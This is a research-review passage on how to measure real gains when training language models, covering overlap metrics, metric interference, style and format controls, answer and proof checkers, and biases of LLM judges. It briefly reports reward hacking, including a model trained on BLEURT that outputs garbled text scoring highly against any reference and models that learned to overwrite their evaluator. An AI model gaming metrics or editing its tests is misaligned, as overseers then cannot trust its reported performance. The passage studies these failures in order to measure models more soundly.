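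Other summarisation studies also give mixed results. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE but lowered scores for how well questions about the article could be answered from the summary. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found that ROUGE rewards gave higher ROUGE scores while a learned reward gave higher human ratings, though only three people rated summaries, and for only 20 articles. By contrast, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences to rewrite, and people found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

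*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model for choosing summaries in best-of-*N* sampling, where a larger *N* means stronger optimisation. Choosing summaries by ROUGE made quality peak at a smaller *N* and at a lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as models improved. It agreed with human labellers on about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50 per cent for models trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. Under strong optimisation, one reward model also became unreliable, giving higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

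Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their evaluation also included measures that, unlike ROUGE and BLEU, don't compare wording with the reference.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for evaluating a model with a metric that has already influenced its output, or with a related metric. The influence is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished answers, and indirect when it affects training.

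The covariance result shows why this inflates scores. Suppose a metric's score is $M = Q + U$, where *Q* is the quality of an answer and *U* is an error unrelated to quality. A related metric gives $M' = Q + U'$. If a model trains on *M*, the averages of *Q*, *M* and *M′* start to rise at rates of

$$\text{Var}(Q), \qquad \text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(U), \qquad \text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(U, U')$$

If the variances are all 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rates are 1, 2 and 1.5, so the training metric shows twice the true gain in quality and the similar metric shows 1.5 times the true gain. A metric whose errors are unrelated to *U* would show the true gain. This invented example shows why replacing one metric with a similar one solves only part of the problem.

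Pombal and colleagues measured the effect in translation. They had their model generate 20 translations of each sentence, then used a metric to choose the one that scored best with the others as references. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation, with the model's ordinary output in the first row. COMET, XCOMET and BLEURT are learned metrics.

| Metric used to choose | COMET | XCOMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
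|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

The translations chosen using each metric scored highest on that metric. Those chosen using COMET also scored higher on XCOMET, a closely related metric, but lower on BLEURT and much lower on BLEU. The lower BLEU scores don't prove that the translations got worse. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training on BLEURT lowered the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 30.2 to 28.9, but human judges found that the translations left out less of the meaning.

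Human judgements confirm that interference can change rankings. At the 2024 WMT translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched the human rankings in comparisons involving this system. COMET scored 0.828, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, scored 0.820 and 0.822, so switching to either would not have improved agreement with people.

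*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a more careful design, with one metric to select translations, five others to evaluate them, and human raters for English to Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, is related to the selection metric, so the human ratings and BLEU are especially useful.

In the worst case, a model learns to produce text that scores well against any reference. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT until it translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same garbled praise of a hotel. This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was "123". During training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent while its BLEU score fell to zero. Training on BLEU or BERTScore caused no such collapse, probably because both match individual tokens, so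 unrelated text can't score well. But fragments such as those in the racing summary can still raise n-gram scores.

### A useful reward can still be poor evidence

The case for *BLEUBERI* depends on the judged benchmarks, the factuality test and the human comparison. A rise in BLEU adds little, because the training would have produced one even if the model had learned only to imitate style. The judged benchmarks aren't fully independent of the reward, since some references came from OpenAI's models, the judge is also an OpenAI model, and LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family. The human comparison avoids that problem but is small.

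Preference training can create interference even if no overlap metric supplies the reward. Pombal and colleagues count preference optimisation as a form of indirect interference when a metric affects the training signal, though they didn't test it. Including reference solutions among the preferred answers can have a similar effect. The training pairs in Anand and colleagues' physics study may have had this effect while also teaching the models some physics, and overlap scores alone can't separate the two.

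## How can a change of style be told apart from a real gain?

A study that measures both overlap and correctness can calculate how much of a rise in overlap came from more answers being correct. Let *p* be the share of correct answers, $m_1$ their mean overlap, and $m_0$ the mean overlap of the wrong answers. Overall mean overlap is $M = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. If training changes all three numbers, then

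$$\Delta M = \Delta p\,(\bar m_1 - \bar m_0) + \bar p\,\Delta m_1 + (1-\bar p)\,\Delta m_0$$

Here Δ is the change, and a bar marks the average of the values before and after training. The first term is the part of the rise due to an increase in correct answers. The other two are the parts due to changes in overlap among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

The following numbers are invented, but their totals resemble Mistral's under PPO in the physics study by Anand and colleagues:

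| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mean overlap, correct answers | 30 | 60 |
| Mean overlap, wrong answers | 24 | 57 |
| Mean overlap, all answers | 25.3 | 58.1 |

In this example, the model solves many more problems, but this accounts for little of the 32.9-point rise in overlap. Correct answers score an average of 4.5 points higher than wrong ones, so the 0.17 increase in the share of correct answers contributes 0.17 × 4.5, or about 0.8 points. About 9 points come from correct answers moving closer to the references, and about 23 from wrong answers doing the same.

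### A bound for the physics study

Anand and colleagues don't report overlap separately for correct and wrong answers, so we can't calculate the three terms for their models. But since METEOR can't exceed 100, Mistral's 17 extra correct answers per hundred can account for at most 17 of the 33.1 points it gained.

The reported averages tighten the bound. The gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers is largest if every correct answer scores 100. It then equals $(100 - M)/(1-p)$, where $M$ is the overall average score and $p$ is the share of correct answers. This gives 94 before PPO and 67 after it, with a mean of 80.5, so the increase in correct answers can explain at most 0.17 × 80.5, or 13.7 points. At least 19 points must have come from answers moving closer to the references without changing from incorrect to correct.

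This assumes that the 100 problems checked for correctness are typical of those scored with METEOR. Sampling error in the 17 doesn't change the conclusion for Mistral under PPO, but it matters for LLaMA2 under DPO, where the interval is wide enough that a change in correct answers could account for the whole gain of 7.6 METEOR points.

Style may not explain all of the rest of Mistral's rise, because a wrong answer also gains overlap if more of its steps are right or if the model remembers a similar solution. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), GPT-4o labelled the wrong answers of models at different stages of fine-tuning as badly formatted, badly reasoned or both. If such labels showed that reasoning errors stayed as common while wrong answers gained overlap, better partial reasoning would be a less likely explanation.

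Another difficulty is that training can move answers from the wrong group to the correct one. Wrong answers with only a small arithmetic slip probably have high overlap, so if training corrects those slips, the average for the remaining wrong answers falls even though their text is the same. Comparing the same problems before and after training avoids this. On problems the model solves both times, a rise in overlap can't come from more correct answers. This comparison needs only the scores for each problem, though in the physics study it would cover at most 21 of the 100 problems.

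### Training on the right style with the wrong content

A placebo arm is a second copy of the model, trained on solutions that have the reference style but wrong content. The rise in its overlap score estimates how much style alone contributes. For preference training, both solutions in each pair would be wrong, and only the preferred one would have the reference style.

That version is still an untested proposal. Several studies from 2025 ran placebo arms, but they used supervised training and measured correct answers instead of overlap. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long solutions written by a reasoning model. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on ten solutions for each benchmark. The table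 gives average accuracy on both studies' mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| Wrong final answer | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| 70 per cent of digits random | 62.0 | – |
| All digits random | 2.7 | – |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 | 52.4 |
| Some characters garbled | – | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | – | 46.7 |
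| Final answer only | – | 8.3 |

The first study's table lists an average of 56.7 for the untrained model, but the model's four test scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in the text. With the correct average of 54.2, solutions with wrong final answers produced a gain 73 per cent as large as correct solutions did in the larger model, and 94 per cent as large in the smaller one. Most of the difference between the two gains in the larger model comes from three problems on AIME, a competition with only 30 problems.

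A placebo arm can raise correctness as well as overlap. These models may have already been able to solve many of the problems and needed to learn how to lay out a solution. That is plausible for the smaller model, since ten examples can't teach much mathematics. But the placebo solutions may also have contained useful mathematics.

In the arm where 70 per cent of digits were random, the right digit still appeared 37 per cent of the time and each wrong one only 7 per cent, assuming a random digit could be anything from 0 to 9. A model that writes the most likely digit would still learn to write the right one. When all the digits were random, this information disappeared and accuracy collapsed. Neither arm is a good placebo, because the first still teaches the right content and the second leaves a model that can't calculate.

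Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, looked at this leakage directly. They read ten solutions with wrong final answers from a Gemma model and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten with correct final answers, four were fundamentally flawed. They then had the model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and trained a smaller Gemma model on different sets of solutions to competition problems:

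| Training solutions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| The same, paraphrased by a model | 20% |
| Model-written, correct final answer | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Model-written, wrong throughout | 8% |

The untrained model solved 12 per cent without examples, so training on thoroughly wrong solutions made it worse. A placebo for overlap should use thoroughly wrong solutions, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Paraphrasing correct solutions, however, apparently made them easier to learn from, so changing the style of the training data can cause a real gain in correctness.

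Output length can also differ between the models being compared. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o imitate the habits of a reasoning model, such as stopping to say "Wait" or to check a result. Training models on these imitations improved their accuracy even when the imitations reached wrong answers. But models trained on the versions with correct answers also wrote much longer solutions, and the extra length may itself have improved accuracy. A comparison of overlap scores would need to account for that difference in length.

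A placebo arm can also show that accuracy is poor evidence about reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a record of a search algorithm's steps, so a program could check whether the model's steps were valid. In the placebo arm, models trained on records swapped between mazes did about as well as those trained on the right ones. Later reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the share of correct paths without consistently making the steps more valid.

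These results may not carry over to other models or harder problems. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training methods such as inaccurate rewards can work surprisingly well on tasks that suit the model but teach it little in more challenging settings, where standard reinforcement learning still works. A placebo arm therefore has to use the same starting model and problems as the training it checks.

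### Giving the untrained model the format

Another control, which takes fewer resources, is to prompt the model before preference training to use the reference format, through instructions or worked examples, and take its overlap score as the baseline. Five short examples more than doubled Mistral's ROUGE-L accuracy on factual questions. If the prompted model adopts the format and the trained model still scores higher, format alone is less likely to explain the gain.

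The prompt can fail to have this effect. Anand and colleagues included a baseline with three worked examples, and it lowered METEOR from 28.59 to 17.59 for Mistral and from 36.65 to 25.28 for LLaMA2. The models may have handled the longer prompt badly, for instance by writing further problems after their answer, so the drop is weak evidence that Mistral's gain under PPO needed more than a few examples to copy. When Yang and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, scores fell on four of their five tests, including from 57.7 to 28.1 on GSM8K. A weak baseline like this makes training look better than it is, so researchers should check that the prompted answers have the intended format.

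*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) makes the most detailed use of a format control, applying it to correctness scores. It tested models trained with RLVR on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Many grading programs look for the final answer in a box, a layout common in mathematics datasets. On one question about average speed, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct.

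Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts an answer in the box or in the text. For four pairs of untrained and trained models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 per cent of it was due to format. Grading by independent LLMs gave a share of 77 per cent. This check needs no new training, and it shows that a direct measure of correctness, like an overlap metric, can rise because of a change in format.

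Asking the models to box their answers did little to solve the problem. The format share was still 79 per cent, because the trained models followed the request more often than the untrained ones. With another prompt, tried on one pair and one benchmark, the share was only 31 per cent, but the untrained model gave no readable answer in 45 per cent of its outputs. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, the share was about 2 per cent, with an interval from −19 to 20. The untrained model in that pair already used the box nearly every time when asked. These figures don't transfer to overlap scores, and Lyu didn't reproduce the developers' published gains.

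The second grading program also has limits. In a trial with a Llama pair, it measured a 19-point drop in accuracy after training, apparently because the trained model put its answers in new places that the program didn't check. Lyu excluded that pair from the 82 per cent figure.

Researchers can train every model on the format instead of prompting for it. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt all the models they compared, including the base models, to the benchmark. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. This is a stronger control than a prompt, but the extra training may teach the base model more than the format and so hide part of a real gain.

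A format-only control also has to run long enough. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for its format improved about as fast during the first 15 steps as one rewarded for correct answers. The paper attributes roughly 85 per cent of the early improvement to format. The format-only model then stopped improving, even after 100 steps. A comparison at step 15 would not have shown what the correctness reward could add.

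Forcing a baseline into an unfamiliar format could also change how well it reasons. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama reasoning model on answers without reasoning, either leaving out the reasoning section or keeping it empty. On chemistry questions, the model then produced valid reasoning sections 0 per cent of the time in one case and 71 per cent in the other.

### Changing what is scored

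Researchers could have a language model rewrite all the answers, from before and after training, in one style and then compute overlap. Any remaining rise in the score would be less likely to come from phrasing or layout. No published study appears to have tried this with overlap scores.

Rewriting the symbolic solution to the resistor problem might produce "The total resistance is 6 ohms so the current is 12 / 6 = 2 amperes", which would raise its ROUGE-L score from 0.25 to 0.89. The wrong answer that copies the reference but ends in 3 amperes would still score higher, at 0.95. Rewriting can therefore remove much of the penalty for an unfamiliar style, but overlap still doesn't measure correctness.

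The rewriter might also correct a mistake, add a missing step or make a new error. Researchers should never give it the reference solution, since it could copy from it, and they should test it on solutions with known mistakes to see whether the mistakes remain. They also need to check that it adopted the requested style, but judges can disagree about this. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), four LLM judges assessed the same 100 rewritten prompts, and the share each accepted as having the right style ranged from 78 to 93 per cent.

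Another option is to leave the answers unchanged and write several reference solutions in different styles. Papineni and colleagues hoped this would make differences of style cancel out in BLEU. It reduces the advantage of matching one author's habits, but the references must also differ in method, or an unusual valid solution will still score badly. More references also tend to raise all scores, so both models need the same set.

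Adding paraphrases can bias scores on multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several paraphrases of every answer option and kept the best score for each. This narrowed score gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC, a set of science questions. But paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, because that option then had more chances to score well.

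For worked solutions, one could similarly compare an answer with a correct reference and a wrong one in the same style. The symbolic resistor solution has a ROUGE-L of 0.25 with the correct reference and 0.20 with a copy of that reference changed to end in 3 amperes. The wrong answer scores 0.95 with the correct reference and 1 with the changed copy. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a positive number for the correct solution and a negative one for the wrong answer, even though the wrong answer scores higher against the correct reference. This idea is also untested, and it would miss some errors. If the model's answer were 4 amperes instead of 3, both scores would be 0.95 and the difference would be zero.

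Length matching tests only whether a change in answer length explains the gain. Researchers can compare answers of similar length from before and after training, or cut off everything after the final answer. If the rise in overlap disappears, it probably came from the model stopping sooner or writing about as much as the references do. This is a suggestion for overlap studies, and there is only indirect evidence on how much it would help.

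In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model expand short texts without changing their facts. At every length, an ordinary embedding model tended to rate a near-copy with one false detail as more similar to the original than the expanded version. The average difference in cosine similarity grew with length, from 0.12 for the least expanded quarter of the texts to 0.22 for the most expanded quarter. Length can thus matter for embedding similarity as well as for n-gram metrics.

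Comparing only answers of similar length can hide a real improvement. If training teaches a model to check its work, the better answers will be longer, and the comparison will leave many of them out. The remaining pairs may also come mostly from easy problems, for which the model wrote short solutions both before and after training. Reporting the length-matched result alongside the full one is safer.

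### Removing near-duplicate problems

The controls so far don't rule out gains from memory. A model that recalls a solution to a similar problem can gain overlap even after rewriting, because it has recalled the steps as well as the style. To test for this, researchers should put all versions of a problem in the same set, either training or test.

Anand and colleagues apparently didn't do this, and a later analysis probably couldn't make up for it. With five versions of each problem, only about 23 of roughly 2,850 test problems would have no other version in the training data, too few to estimate precisely the gain on new problems.

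A benchmark's training and test sets may be very similar even when it is split in the ordinary way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same test performance as training directly on the test set. They conclude that such benchmarks can't reliably show further progress. Removing exact copies wouldn't solve this, since problems of the same type would remain.

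Finding near-duplicates is difficult for the same reasons overlap is a poor grader. A search for shared words will miss a paraphrased problem. A search by embedding similarity may find it, but filtering this way could also remove different problems on the same topic and leave a test that is harder or less varied than the original. If the dataset's creators recorded which problem each variant came from, that record is more reliable than a similarity score.

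### Embeddings trained to ignore style

One could also try to build a metric that responds only to content, instead of changing the answers. Adeola's *Focus On Facts* introduces FOF-80M, an embedding model with this aim. It trains on sets of three texts: an original, a longer rewrite that should contain the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one set, the original describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy replaces magnesium with beryllium. Training rewards the model for placing the original closer to the rewrite than to the near-copy.

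The model ranked the rewrite first in 0.42 per cent of 8,327 test cases before this training and in 29.37 per cent afterwards. This is a large improvement, but it is still below the 50 per cent that random choice would reach. The average similarity of the rewrites nevertheless overtook that of the near-copies, so a minority of cases with wide margins must have outweighed the many that were still in the wrong order.

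Adeola reports several failures that would matter for worked solutions. FOF-80M penalises omissions, so it would probably give a low score to a short solution that leaves out an obvious step. The similarity score for one news summary fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because the summary left out details in the article, even though experts considered it fully accurate. Shared names can also inflate the score. A summary about Liverpool footballers made false claims about one of them, yet its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89. A physics solution that uses the right quantities in the wrong relation might also score too high.

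On a set of news summaries, the correlation between a summary's similarity to its article and experts' ratings of its factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. The model did become less sensitive to style. On separate texts, each written in several styles, the average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the model's precision at finding the other versions of a text in a large collection fell from 98.8 to 88.4 per cent.

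The training data could explain part of the improvement. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the near-copies 116, so the model may have learned to favour expanded text. Adeola found no sign that longer rewrites had an advantage over shorter ones, but nearly all the rewrites were much longer than the near-copies, so this doesn't rule out a preference for length. No human checked how often the rewrites accidentally changed a fact. Adeola recommends the model for studying how facts survive changes of style, but not as a general measure of factuality.

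Other attempts suggest that separating style from content is hard in principle as well as in practice. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) split embeddings of headlines into a content part and a style part, but the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. *Content vs. Form* (2026) studied scored student writing and found that measures of style could account for about 98 per cent of the score variation that content embeddings explained, so removing everything correlated with style from those embeddings would have left almost nothing that predicted the scores.

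Researchers might measure the change in style separately and see whether it accompanies the rise in overlap. But metrics built for style may not measure it much better than BLEU does. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark for recognising matching styles, BLEU had an accuracy of 0.733 and the best style embedding had 0.722. Both style embeddings and n-gram metrics such as BLEU were less accurate on text written by language models, and the embeddings lost more accuracy.

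## What should be measured instead?

Researchers should measure what they claim to have improved. They need to check a model's answers if they claim it solves more problems, and also its steps if they claim it reasons better.

| Claim about the trained model | Main measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More of its final answers are right | Answer checker | Right answers reached by invalid steps |
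| Its programs do what the task asks | Tests | Errors on inputs that no test covers |
| It proves more theorems | Proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Its steps are valid | Experts, or a judge calibrated against them | Errors that the graders overlook |
| People prefer its answers | Blinded users | Whether the answers are right |

### Checking final answers

The easiest check to run extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. A program strips the formatting, then tests whether the two are equal as numbers or algebraic expressions. The wording of the solution doesn't matter, and 1/2 matches 0.5.

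These programs rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct.

A checker's settings matter a great deal. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their value and gave the rewrites to four checkers. On the forms of answer each checker is meant to handle, acceptance ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent. The two lowest figures came from two configurations of the same software library, and these configurations disagreed on half of the rewrites. Most of their failures involved spaces and punctuation. Sometimes a checker accepted an expression but rejected it when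 a full stop followed. Real models don't punctuate their answers like Xin's rewrites, so these figures aren't error rates for an actual evaluation. But if training changes how a model punctuates, its measured accuracy could change for that reason alone.

Numerical tolerance is another problem. One of Xin's checkers accepts any number within 0.01 per cent of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. The same tolerance is too strict for much of physics. In the mass–energy problem from Anand and colleagues' study, the reference answer is 2.27 × 10¹⁶ joules. A model that doesn't round gets 2.2694 × 10¹⁶, which differs by 0.03 per cent, so this checker would mark it wrong. It would be better to set the tolerance for each problem, with exact equality for counts, perhaps 1 per cent for measured quantities, and a separate check of the units.

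Equivalent answers can be hard to recognise with fixed rules. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference lists ten integers, and the model gives the same ten in two separate boxes. A standard checker rejected the model's answer, while OpenAI's o3 model accepted it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to compare, and less for the numerical answers common in competition problems.

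This task is fairly easy for an LLM judge, because it is given the question and the reference answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer matches. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture knowledge, a judge matched the experts' consensus on 89.4 per cent of answers, while two experts agreed with each other on 90.9 per cent. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model trained for this task, whose largest version was right on 95.1 per cent of knowledge questions but only 84.1 per cent of mathematics questions.

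LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones. Researchers can therefore count every answer the rule-based checker accepts, send its rejections to a judge, and have a person inspect a sample of those the judge accepts.

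### Running programs and checking formal proofs

Tests for code usually fail in the other direction, by passing programs that are wrong. For example, a program that goes through a list only once, swapping neighbours that are out of order, sorts 2, 1, 3 correctly but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. It passes if every test resembles the first list. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. In 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

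More tests don't always give a more accurate score. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a stricter set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. In one study, 61.9 per cent of them were defective and rejected the reference repair. Researchers should therefore run every new test on a known correct program and several known wrong ones. They should also keep the tests where the model can't edit them, since some models in the survey learned to overwrite their evaluator.

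Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, so fluent writing or resemblance to a reference proof doesn't help a proof pass. The remaining weakness is that the problem may be mistranslated into formal language. If a translator accidentally assumes that some number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

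Software can check part of this translation by trying to prove that two formal statements are equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) accepted no false matches on its test set, compared with 8 for an earlier system, but it recognised only 65.6 per cent of the true matches. A person still has to read the pairs it does not accept. For most physics word problems, writing the formal statement would probably take longer than grading the solution, so formal proof is mainly useful for studies of mathematical proof.

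### Grading the steps

Someone has to read the solutions to check a claim about reasoning. Language models can do some of this reading, but in the best recent tests they often miss errors.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training mark 888 proofs written by language models, then asked other models to judge the same proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the model also gave a sound explanation of what was wrong.

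| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Errors of this size would badly distort a reported score. If 20 per cent of a model's proofs were valid, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 69 per cent of all the model's proofs and GPT-5.5 about 37 per cent. The proofs used to test these judges were unusually hard to assess, because Kong and colleagues had selected ones on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts. Newer judges may also do better.

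Judges seem to do better with access to a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof alongside the one to be graded, on olympiad problems that experts had marked. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120b's published precision and recall imply that it rejected about 82 per cent of the failing ones, against 39 per cent in the table above. The two sets of proofs differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. But it is consistent with the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the same judge did far better when it could see the experts' reasoning.

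Grayzel also found that expensive judges had no clear advantage on pass-or-fail decisions. On 200 of the proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts 87.5 per cent of the time and cost \$0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 per cent of the time and cost \$32.45. Failing every proof would have given 71.5 per cent agreement, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which was 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.68 for Opus. When three cheap judges all had to pass a proof, precision was 0.855, compared with 0.744 for a majority vote. About one in seven of the proofs that passed under the stricter rule were still bad, and the rule rejected more good proofs than the majority vote did.

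Finding the faulty step is harder than noticing that a solution is wrong. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 recognised 73 to 97 per cent of fully correct solutions but located the first error in only 5 to 10 per cent of the flawed ones. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate errors even when they could see the reference solution. The models also wrote a corrected version of each student's own attempt. In a human-checked sample, most models got these corrections right more than 93 per cent of the time and usually kept the student's style. Such a correction could serve as a reference solution for that student, so that a difference in method or phrasing would no longer look like an error.

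Researchers also have to decide how to combine step grades into a grade for the whole solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collected human marks for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A model can also raise its share of correct steps just by writing more trivial ones, which makes that measure easier to inflate than the share of solutions without a serious error. Kong and colleagues asked experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. Marking only the first error would have missed this distinction, because the first error is often a slip.

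A rubric, or list of criteria, makes grading more consistent, but its author decides what earns credit. *QEDBENCH* (2026) uses two rubrics for university proofs. One follows the textbook definitions of the relevant course, and the other allows a proof to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial, so the same proof could pass under only one of them. A rubric for worked problems should therefore specify which steps a solution may omit and allow any valid method.

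Experts disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two experts applying the same criteria reached a kappa of 0.59. Two of the three LLM judges tested agreed with the experts slightly better, at 0.60 and 0.61. Human marks can also be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that its strict procedure had rejected although the dataset's annotators had marked them correct. In many of the proofs rejected by the strongest models, the models had found serious errors that the annotators had missed.

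Automatic proof grades look much more reliable when they are averaged for each model. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), average automatic grades for 14 models correlated with human grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. The paper recommends using human checking alongside the grader when individual grades have to be right. As the earlier results for BLEU and CodeBLEU showed, high correlations across very different models don't show that a grader can measure a small change in one model.

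### Do judges reward style too?

Replacing overlap with an LLM judge would achieve little if the judge also rewarded style. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, made a strong case that judges do. They asked judges for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on style, correctness and other qualities. Across models, the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score. When they changed an important fact in each of one model's answers, the model's score fell by 13 per cent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic by 96 per cent.

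The correlations are weaker evidence than the alterations, because the correctness score also correlated at 0.88 with the overall score. The judges had no reference answers and chose the response they preferred, which isn't the same as deciding whether 2 amperes is right. But many studies of preference training report this kind of preference score.

More recent work finds formatting is still a serious problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share on which it preferred the plain one. The score was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while those four judges chose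 it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers (0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B). But when Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, the same model had a bias score of 0.44 in favour of the longer ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Both results can hold because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so a judge can prefer padding even when the correlation is small. The padding test is more relevant to a study of training that makes answers longer.

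The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found that the most affected judge, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position by 19 percentage points over an even split, although its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. Getting the same verdict again therefore doesn't show that it is right. A judge's ranking can also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness. The judges' kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so some are much better suited to grading reasoning than others.

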